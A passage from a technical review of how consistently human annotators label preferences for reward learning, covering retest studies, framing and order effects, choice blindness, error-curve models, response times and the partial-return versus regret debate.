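The earlier kidney study has a similar analysis that is harder to interpret. Logistic models fitted to two sessions by the same person made the same prediction on 83% of possible pairs, compared with 78% for models of two different people. However, 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. When Boerstler and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated participant who applied a fixed list of rules without error, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs. A Boltzmann-rational participant with fixed utilities would score lower than that because of noise in their answers, so the drop from 89% to 83% may not reflect drift.

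Answers drifted somewhat over two weeks, at least on moral questions that most participants had probably never thought about. Treating utilities as fixed looks like a tolerable approximation for about half of these people and a poor one for the rest.

### Which answer comes first

Both kidney studies shuffled left and right between repeats, so their instability figures mix in any order effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger dataset, allows a direct check for one. Paid annotators compared 40,476 pairs of chatbot answers. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They scored each pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better).

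The mean score was −0.003, so neither position had an advantage overall. Programming questions were a partial exception, with a mean of −0.128 in favour of Response 1. This is small on such a scale but about six standard errors from zero, so it is not due to chance. The annotators may not have caused it, since Wang and colleagues note that some models' responses may have appeared in one position more often than the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers the same possible explanation for a 5.1% gap in favour of the second response in an older dataset.

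A mean order effect near zero rules out only a bias that most annotators share. If some people favour whatever they read first and others favour whatever they read last, these biases cancel in the average but still distort individual labels. A tester would have to show the same person the same pair in both orders to detect this.

Order can matter much more with longer lists. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports an experiment in an online labour market where raters chose among six descriptions in random order. They picked the first one 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. Up to about 13% of them may not have read the options at all. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than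 when the site randomised positions. The advantage of first place grew with the number of answers. Order probably has a fairly small effect when annotators compare two chatbot answers side by side.

Earlier items can also affect a label. While rescoring texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that a run of very subjective texts made them score the next one as more objective than they otherwise would have. The arrangement of questions about a single text matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when a question about hate speech was on the same screen, but 33.8% when the two questions came one after the other in one of the two possible orders. Comparisons between two texts should be less affected than these judgements of single texts, since a change of standard applies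 to both options. But chatbot answers can differ in several ways at once, and an earlier item could still change which difference stands out.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Social scientists have two older explanations for why people change their answers, and neither requires a stored utility. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that RLHF research has neglected both.

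The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question on separate occasions, their answers were often only weakly related. He thought many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change markedly when "don't know" is an option.

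Paul Slovic, a psychologist, argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Their answers reflect things they care about, but how the question is asked affects which of those things count. For example, people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They also respond differently to a treatment when its "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

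Suppose an annotator prefers the friendly answer about the wine stain on Monday and the blunt one on Friday. Under the hidden-utility model, the two answers are close in value and noise tipped the choice. If Converse's account fits this annotator, they have no view on how chatbots should answer such questions, and neither choice reflects a preference. If Slovic's account fits, something on Friday, perhaps the previous item, made them think more about accuracy.

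These explanations differ from the model more in their psychology than in their mathematics. In the formula, someone with no opinion who clicks at random has a utility gap of zero, so a learner that infers a gap of zero from the clicks is right to do so. And if considerations come to mind at random, a constructed preference behaves like a fixed average plus noise, which is more or less Thurstone's model. Ghafouri and colleagues take a similar view, saying that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to treat that as a weak preference and train on it. Problems arise when an irrelevant factor, such as position or wording, consistently pushes answers in one direction.

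### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score shifts within a person.

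| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates overstate how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, pairs were matched by prompt, not by reply. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the person gave different scores to different replies, as a rater should.

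The median of 56.4% has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. It is hard to reconcile with the pooled rate of 19.9% and seems to come from a different pool. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM's raters usually saw two to four replies to a prompt side by side, so most of these pairs are probably rival replies to one prompt, which the rater scored differently because one was better. If so, the figure is almost no evidence of whether people contradict themselves.

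The 35.7% for PluriHarms is inflated too. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one such pair, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In 106 cases across these four pairs, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers include these cases in the 240 "inconsistent" ones, but class them as consistent in a later analysis.

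The three remaining pairs are a fairer test of framing, because the researchers judged that each pair made the same request in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 pairs of scores, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Large differences like these could still be noise. If the wording itself were steering people, the average should move as well, and it did so on only one pair:

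| Prompts about | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators changed their answers by over 30 points, but in both directions, so the mean hardly changed. A model with a lot of noise can fit this. On the reactor prompts, the mean shifted by 15 points. But one wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other maximising power output, and a lay reader might reasonably find the second less sinister. A single researcher decided that the two were equivalent. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, only one of two reworded pairs showed a significant shift. This is some evidence of a framing effect, but it comes from very few prompts.

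### The 44 exact repeats

In 44 cases from PRISM, the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, which is the closest the paper comes to a true retest. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, including that one. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. For example, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive, got scores of 87 and 54. Four were measurement artifacts, where the rater seemed confused or inattentive, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. They considered the last one a genuine but unsettled opinion.

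These shares don't describe annotation in general. The researchers picked the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show the base rate. They also assigned the categories by judgement, partly from the content. If nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, a large swing on one is a non-attitude almost by definition, and they put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, where the paper argues the problem matters most. There were probably so few because chatbots seldom give the same reply twice except to something like "Hello".

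These are also ratings rather than comparisons, and ratings can change without any change in preference. Someone who scores two answers 60 and 40 on Monday and 90 and 70 on Friday has raised each score by 30 points but still prefers the same answer by the same margin. A rater who gives a greeting 10 because it is trivial and later 100 because nothing is wrong with it has changed how they use the scale, but might still choose consistently between two greetings. The kidney and chatbot retests are better evidence about the labels that Bradley-Terry models normally use, and they show much less inconsistency.

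### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

The paper's most important claim, if it holds, is that annotators' inconsistency leans in one direction, so it doesn't average out over many labels as random errors do.

To measure how consistent each annotator was, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance in random groups of the same person's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm score was −0.65. They then simulated panels of five annotators, who voted on whether each prompt was harmful. When they drew the panels only from the more consistent half, the majority verdict flipped for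 18.6% of prompts.

However, this measure doesn't repeat any prompts. A person who gives every prompt in a theme a 95 gets a low ratio, while a person who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones gets a higher one. The lenient annotators may simply have been drawing finer distinctions. Strict scores also bunch near the top of the scale, which could lower their variance within harmful themes. The strong correlation seems mainly to reflect how people spread their scores, not whether they would give the same score again.

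The flipped verdicts are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The filter removes half of the annotators, and the half that remains is stricter. Keeping only the consistent half flips the verdict on 17 prompts, but keeping only the other half also flips 11. The data don't show that the stricter verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen for it in advance.

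### Could a richer noise model absorb the pattern?

One could object that all of this is still noise, which the field knows how to model. A developer could give each annotator their own parameters, add effects for particular items, and estimate both from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss this objection and call it the strongest version of the standard view.

They agree that such models exist but deny that more parameters would be enough, because different kinds of answer need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude or give it little weight. A constructed preference carries information, but only about what the person thinks under that framing, so the developer should ask in a better way. If the answer is a measurement artifact, the task needs fixing. They add that a standard noise model handles errors worst when they lean in one direction, and cite the lenient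 harm ratings.

The first half of this answer is convincing, with a qualification. A noise model can account for non-attitudes if people without opinions answer at random, and for order effects if the order was recorded. Wording effects are much harder to model, because most prompts appear in only one version and no model can recover how people would have answered another. The second half depends on the harm ratings, which are the weakest evidence in the paper. The proposed remedy is sensible either way, and inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that slipping repeats into 5% to 8% of each annotator's items would raise labelling costs by 5% to 10%.

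### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters ask people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly hand them the photo of the other one, and ask them to explain their choice. Most people don't notice the swap, and they give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

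Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one. The page had no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the pair.

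Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment measured whether participants remembered the text they had picked and were willing to contradict the page, so it doesn't show that their original labels were unstable. They had already chosen when the swap happened, and Wu did not describe asking them to choose again. Someone with perfectly stable utilities could fail at both after reading a series of short, unfamiliar texts. Some participants also noticed more than they reported. A trial counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen,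 and some undetected justifications described the original choice instead of the answer on the page. By Wu's broader measure, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who reported no swaps at the time described the manipulation afterwards.

Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, because a participant who notices and says nothing produces the same corrupted label. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the system stores the original click. Wu also trained reward models on corrupted labels, but those experiments test how much damage wrong labels would do, not how common they are. A more informative result is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably close calls or matters of taste, and people have less reason to remember which of two similar answers they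 preferred.

The experiment casts much more doubt on written justifications. Many projects ask for them as a quality check, and Wang and colleagues required one or two sentences with every label. Wu found that justifications for swapped answers were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. A plausible justification is therefore weak evidence that the annotator had that reason when they chose the answer.

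Choice blindness could affect whether annotators give the same answer again. Wu cites earlier work in which people who had unknowingly defended a face they rejected were more likely to choose it later. If the same happens with chatbot answers, then people's belief that they chose an answer helps create their preference for it, as Slovic's account would suggest. To test this, researchers would need to show participants the same pairs a few days later and compare their answers on the swapped pairs with those on the rest.

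## Do annotators err more when the options are closer in value?

In the retests, people changed their answers more often on close pairs, the property that Freedman and colleagues cite in defence of the Boltzmann formula. The formula implies a weak claim, that errors become rarer as the utility gap widens, and a strong claim, that the error rate falls along a logistic curve and approaches zero when one option is far better than the other.

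Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the logistic shape of the error curve to an assumption about how annotators' personal biases are distributed. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly, so the exact curve doesn't matter. It does matter for a HUB agent, which uses the curve to convert error rates into utility gaps and gets the wrong gaps if the curve is wrong.

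### Measuring the gap without the choices

A test of even the weak claim can easily be circular, so the value gap has to be measured independently of the labels. Suppose annotators choose A over B 55% of the time and C over D 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives the first pair a small gap and the second a large one. Reporting more "errors" on the first pair would then only restate the percentages.

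Experiments on perception measure the gap between options on a physical scale. If people have to say which of two weights is heavier, the experimenter knows the difference in grams. People more or less guess when the weights are nearly equal and seldom err when they are far apart. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is a rating that people give before they choose. In an experiment published by Ian Krajbich and colleagues in 2010, 39 people rated snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. They picked the higher-rated snack more reliably when the ratings were further apart. The second kidney study in the previous section found the same pattern. It estimated gaps only from questions that were not repeated, so the answers used to measure errors were not also used to estimate the gaps.

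The time people take to choose is another independent clue to how close two options are in value. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked 42 students and 164 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to choose between pairs of mathematicians, films and other familiar things. The students took about 2 seconds to choose between Carl Gauss and Guillaume de l'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%.

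The slow answers suggest that many individual students found the choice close. Each person saw each pair once, so the split could also have come from two groups of film fans with firm and opposite tastes, but people with firm tastes should answer quickly. Across all the pairs, students took longer over those that split them more evenly, with a correlation of 0.84 in the paper's text and 0.74 in its summary table. For the crowd workers, the figures are 0.55 and 0.35. On either set of figures, the weak claim looks right for simple choices between familiar things.

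### Calibration curves for reward models

The best-known curve for chatbot answers comes from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 plotted how often annotators preferred the answer that a reward model scored higher against the gap between the two scores, using held-out pairs. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident: annotators preferred the higher-scored answer a little more often than the logistic curve predicted.

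This is decent evidence for the weak claim, because the reward model had not seen the labels it was predicting, but it is much weaker evidence for the strong one. Nobody measured the gaps independently of the network, and training pushes the network's scores towards values that make the logistic formula fit the labels. If annotators never pick the better answer more than 95% of the time, a flexible network can learn to keep any two answers within about 2.9 points of each other. Its calibration curve will then look perfectly logistic, even though the annotators' error rate never approaches zero.

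### Strength labels and ties

On many annotation forms, annotators rate how much better the chosen answer is, which seems to measure the gap in value directly. The small chatbot retest described earlier weakly supports this, since people repeated "much better" verdicts somewhat more often than "slightly better" ones.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and less direct test on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers, with four annotations for each pair. Their method ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' rewards in higher-ranked comparisons. If the signal carries information about the gap in value, the reward model should do better on new data. They tried three signals, including response times (discussed below), and tested the reward models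 on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Ranking by the annotators' own labels of "clear" or "slight" preference gained 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ranking by agreement among the four annotators gained 3.0 points.

Annotators' reports of how strongly they preferred an answer added very little. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these reports are noisy, and that an imbalance between the two labels limited how many rankings they could build. Agreement between annotators worked better, but it is calculated from their choices, so it can't independently measure the gap in value between the options. The agreement results do show that a reward model generalises better when it gives closer scores to answers that annotators disagree about.

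Ties are a cruder label of preference strength. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, which Ameli and colleagues build on, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two options falls below a threshold. If equal options tie 20% of the time, the model predicts ties 16% of the time at a gap of 1 and 4% at a gap of 3. Chatbot Arena shows a similar pattern. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found fewer ties where one chatbot was clearly stronger (correlation −0.575).

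However, the gap in overall quality between two chatbots can differ from the gap between the two answers a voter sees. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the questions in 3,000 Arena comparisons, and found ties 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two chatbots that both name the right capital city will tie, even if one is far better overall. Such a tie is still consistent with the weak claim, since the answers are equally good. Ties like this probably also help explain why models with a single parameter for ties fit the Arena data badly.

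Leaving out ties also makes closely matched options look further apart in value than they are, because only the votes of people who saw a difference remain.

### What lapses do to the curve

The strong claim fails if annotators sometimes answer without regard to the options. Let λ be the share of answers that are lapses, and suppose that a lapsing annotator picks either option with equal chance. The probability of choosing the better option is then

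P = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ),

where Δ is the utility gap and σ is the logistic function from the choice rule. With a lapse rate of 10%, P can never exceed 95%, however wide the gap. A learner that ignores lapses takes the extra errors as a sign that the options are close. This is what happens with β = 1:

| True gap | Picks the better option, no lapses | Picks the better option, 10% lapses | Gap inferred if the learner ignores lapses |
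|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 2.9 |

The inferred gap in value between two answers is almost correct when the true gap is small, but an answer 5 points better looks nearly the same as one 10 points better. More labels don't help, because the inferred gap converges to the wrong value.

It is less clear how common lapses are. The 10% in the table is the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017. In the first kidney study, though, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs. If people choose at random when they lapse, they lapsed at most 2% of the time on those pairs. But the study asked people to confirm every choice, which isn't done in ordinary annotation, and the options were short lists of features rather than long texts.

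Wang and Zaman found signs that their crowd workers answered less carefully than their students, whom a researcher supervised. The workers averaged 2.1 seconds per choice, compared with 3.2 for the students. On an average pair, 30% of the workers chose the less popular item, compared with 21% of the students. The link between close choices and slow ones was also weaker for the workers. All of this would follow if some workers were clicking without looking, or if they were looking but deciding in a hurry. More varied tastes among the workers could also partly explain their more even splits.

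Lapses can't fully explain why error rates appear not to approach zero when the options are far apart in value. In the chatbot retest, the repeat rate for "much better" verdicts was 73.9%. If lapses were the only cause, about three answers in ten would have to be random. It seems more likely that many of the options in those pairs were not very far apart in value.

### When is a noisy teacher more informative?

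The HUB framework relies on the strong claim to show that an agent can sometimes learn more from a noisy teacher than from a reliable one. The argument comes from *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023). Suppose that A is slightly better than B. A perfectly rational teacher picks A every time, so the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much. A noisy teacher usually picks A but sometimes picks B, and the learner can infer from the proportion that the gap is small.

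The best teacher therefore depends on what the learner already knows. Barnett and colleagues find that a high β is more useful when the learner doesn't know which option is better or considers a very wide range of gaps possible, but a lower β is more useful once the learner knows the order and has a rough idea of the gap. They simulated a restaurant recommender that could ask any of 21 teachers, with β values from 0 to 4. The recommender learned more accurate rewards when it chose the teacher expected to give the most information than when it always asked the most rational one, and the β it chose fell as learning went on.

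The mathematics is sound, and it is possible to say how noisy the ideal teacher is. For a learner that knows β, the statistical information that one label carries about the gap is

β²p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of picking the better option. For a fixed gap, this is greatest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which means a teacher who errs about 8% of the time. A more reliable teacher makes too few mistakes to count. A much noisier one makes so many that the gap barely affects them.

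In the conference example, the gap between application papers and benchmark papers is 3. The table shows roughly how many questions about that pair the system must ask to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1. The middle row describes a hypothetical professor with the ideal amount of noise, and the other two rows describe professors from the example.

| β | Picks the better paper | Questions needed |
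|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 40,000 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 20 |
| 50 | practically always | more than 10^61 |

Freedman and colleagues remark that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50. This is true for the size of the gap, but a run of 1,000 steps is too short to measure it from either professor's feedback. The algorithm's good results on this problem probably come more from the order of the papers, which the reliable professor reveals almost at once, and from the short list of possible utilities that the agent considers.

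All of this assumes that the teacher's mistakes depend on the gap as the formula prescribes. A professor who always knows which paper is better but answers one question in ten at random would err 5% of the time on every pair, so the errors would contain no information about the gaps. A learner that assumes the logistic curve would still infer the same gap for every pair.

A mixture of the two kinds of error can change a decision. Suppose a professor has β = 1 and a 10% lapse rate, and the system can ask unlimited questions. Applications are worth 7 more than theory papers, and benchmarks 4 more. A system that ignores lapses ranks the three kinds of paper correctly but infers differences of only 2.9 and 2.6. The simplest inference procedure that Freedman and colleagues describe builds its utilities up from the worst item, so it would put ICLR 2.3 points above pure theory and ICML 2.7 points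 above. The system would keep sending the student to ICML indefinitely, although ICLR is better by a full point.

If the lapse rate is known, the system can correct for it, but it needs many more labels. With β = 1, distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 7 by two standard errors takes about 900 labels on each pair without lapses and about 15,000 with them.

Even when teachers never lapse, the inferred gap depends on the shape of the error curve at wide gaps. If a teacher errs once in 1,000 comparisons, the logistic curve implies a gap of 6.9 when β is 1, while a bell-curve model scaled to agree with it at 75% implies 5.0. The two curves are hard to tell apart on ordinary data, so a learner that infers wide gaps from rare mistakes depends heavily on which curve the modeller chose, usually for convenience. The argument for noisy teachers is safest for moderate gaps and for teachers whose error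 curve has been measured. Barnett and colleagues list among the limitations of their analysis that it assumes β is known and constant and that teachers have no systematic biases.

### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

When two options differ widely in utility, nearly everyone chooses the same one, so choices carry little information about the size of the gap. Response times might provide that information. Psychologists usually connect choices and response times through the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In this model, evidence builds up while a person compares two options, following a random walk that drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the utility gap. The person chooses an option when the evidence reaches that option's threshold.

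If the threshold is b and the gap is v, the chance of choosing the better option is σ(2bv). This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2b. The average decision time is (b/v)tanh(bv), or b² when the options are equal. With b = 1, in the model's own units of time:

| Utility gap | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

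People decide more slowly and make more errors when the options are closer in value. As the gap in value grows from 3 to 6, their choices hardly change but their decision time halves, so decision times can distinguish pairs that look identical in the labels.

The model also changes the meaning of β, which now measures how much evidence a person waits for before deciding, and so reflects caution as much as ability. Doubling this threshold doubles β and makes a decision between equal options take four times as long. An annotator who starts to hurry, perhaps because the pay is per item, would have a lower β even though their utilities hadn't changed.

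Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the model to learn preferences faster. For each pair of options, they estimated v/b by dividing a person's average choice (coded as +1 or −1) by their average decision time, then combined these ratios across many pairs with a linear regression. They tested the method on three existing datasets, in which 42 people chose between food gambles, 31 accepted or refused snacks against a fixed reference snack, and 39 chose between two snacks. The method had to find each person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. On all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes with response times added than with choices alone. In a separate test on synthetic data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and made little difference when they were weak.

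However, Li and colleagues simulated the answers to the algorithm's questions. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's data in the three datasets, then drew choices and response times from the fitted model. The result shows how much response times would help if people behaved like the model, with realistic parameters. John Clithero, who collected the accept-or-refuse data, ran a better test using real choices. In a 2018 paper, he fitted the model to the accept-or-refuse answers, used it to predict the same people's choices between two snacks, and reported that response times improved the predictions.

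The basic model also predicts that, on any one pair, a person's unusual answers take as long, on average, as their usual ones. The first kidney study seems to contradict this, because the unusual answers took longer. Pooling answers across people could produce this difference even if everyone followed the model, because the people who found the pair closest would be both slower and less consistent. Letting the drift vary from one occasion to the next would also produce it.

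Two later papers study response times in settings closer to RLHF. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers anonymous labellers with different tastes, each of whom may give only one label. It proves that their average preference can't be identified from choices alone, but can be identified from choices and response times together if all the labellers follow the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold.

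The shared threshold is a strong assumption, since Li and colleagues' fits to the food gambles gave thresholds from 0.7 to 2.5 among 42 people. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Using response times as well as choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. This is an error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is small, and the target was itself an average of Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices.

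Kaufmann and colleagues ran the only one of these tests on chatbot labels. They assumed only that a given annotator's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences, which is much weaker than assuming a full drift-diffusion model. In simulations with built-in response times, their method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. On MultiPref's chatbot labels, where the times came from real annotators, it performed poorly, and they concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset.

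They suspect the annotation form. MultiPref's workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and write justifications, and the recorded time covers all of these tasks. A fairer test would log the moment of choice before asking for anything else. It would still have to account for reading time, which for two long answers could easily be much longer than the second or two that people need to choose between snacks.

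## What do annotators compare, and can they be trained to compare what the model assumes?

A learner can use the right error curve but the wrong assumption about what annotators are comparing. This is unlikely with snacks, but it can easily happen with segments, which contain several events and usually stop before the task ends.

### Partial return and regret

Most researchers who learn rewards from segments assume that annotators compare partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a segment:

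partial return = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour in a segment fell short of the best available. Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the largest total reward that an agent could still collect from there. If actions have predictable results, then

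regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

V(start) is the best total that was possible when the segment began. The bracketed term is the best total that is still possible, including the reward already earned in the segment. Regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. Both models use the same logistic choice rule, but in the regret model lower values are better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a crash is looming at the start, but the car gets away with a scrape. Suppose that ordinary driving earns nothing, a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100:

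| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

If people compare partial return, they will prefer the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. If they compare regret, they will prefer the car that escaped.

The two models also give different results when the reward is the same at every step until the end, as in chess or a race to a goal. If each step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4 respectively, because the agent that went the wrong way has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started.

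When chance affects the results, regret is the sum over all steps of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. This ignores luck. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins, because it was a bad bet. A related quantity, the change in expected return, includes luck:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start).

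For the winning ticket it is large and positive. In a world without chance, it is simply regret with the sign reversed.

### The delivery game

To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game with known rewards. Players drove a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 or $2 in fuel, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments on a 10 × 10 map.

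Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted held-out labels, using the true rewards and fitting only their scale:

| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
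| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate fitted weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 |

The model with fitted weights includes partial return and regret as special cases, so it is a useful benchmark for both. Partial return achieves half of that model's improvement over guessing, and regret achieves about five sixths. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the best weights were 0.94 for the value at the end and −0.53 for the value at the start, compared with 1 and −1 under regret and 0 and 0 under partial return. So people cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned on the way, but they allowed for a bad starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

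The losses show which model fits better, but not whether either fits well, because nobody measured the noise floor and each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the difference in loss would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of pairs.

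The most convincing evidence comes from pairs with a fixed difference in partial return. When one segment earned exactly $1 less than the other, people's choices still correlated with how much each segment improved the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The same was true when the difference was $2. If people compared only partial return, this correlation would not exist, whatever the shape of their error curve.

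Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed share of random answers to each model, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but this improved none of them. The result is only weak evidence that annotators don't lapse, because anyone who lapsed on a pair with a sheep collision risked being among the 35 people the researchers dropped.

### Why regret is easier to learn from

The researchers next used the labels to learn a reward function and computed the best driving policy for it. They scored each policy under the true rewards, with 0 for driving at random and 1 for driving optimally. With about 180 labels or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time, though the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

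The partial-return model did this well only with extra labels. On the first 1,437 labels alone, it scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. The researchers therefore collected a second batch designed to help the partial-return model. The crucial additions were pairs in which a segment reached the end of the game in fewer than three moves.

The partial-return model's difficulty is mathematical, and it would remain even if people compared partial return perfectly. Suppose that the true reward is −1 for each move, so the van should finish quickly. If the learner adds 2 to the reward for every move, each three-move segment gains 6. The gap between any two such segments stays the same, so the labels fit the new reward exactly as well as the old one. But each move now earns 1, and the best policy is to drive around forever and never deliver anything.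 A segment that ends after one move gains only 2 from the same change, so comparing it with a three-move segment can show which reward is right. (This assumes that nothing counts after the game ends.)

Regret doesn't have this problem. If each move earned 1, driving towards the destination would be a mistake, and people who compared regret would label the pairs differently.

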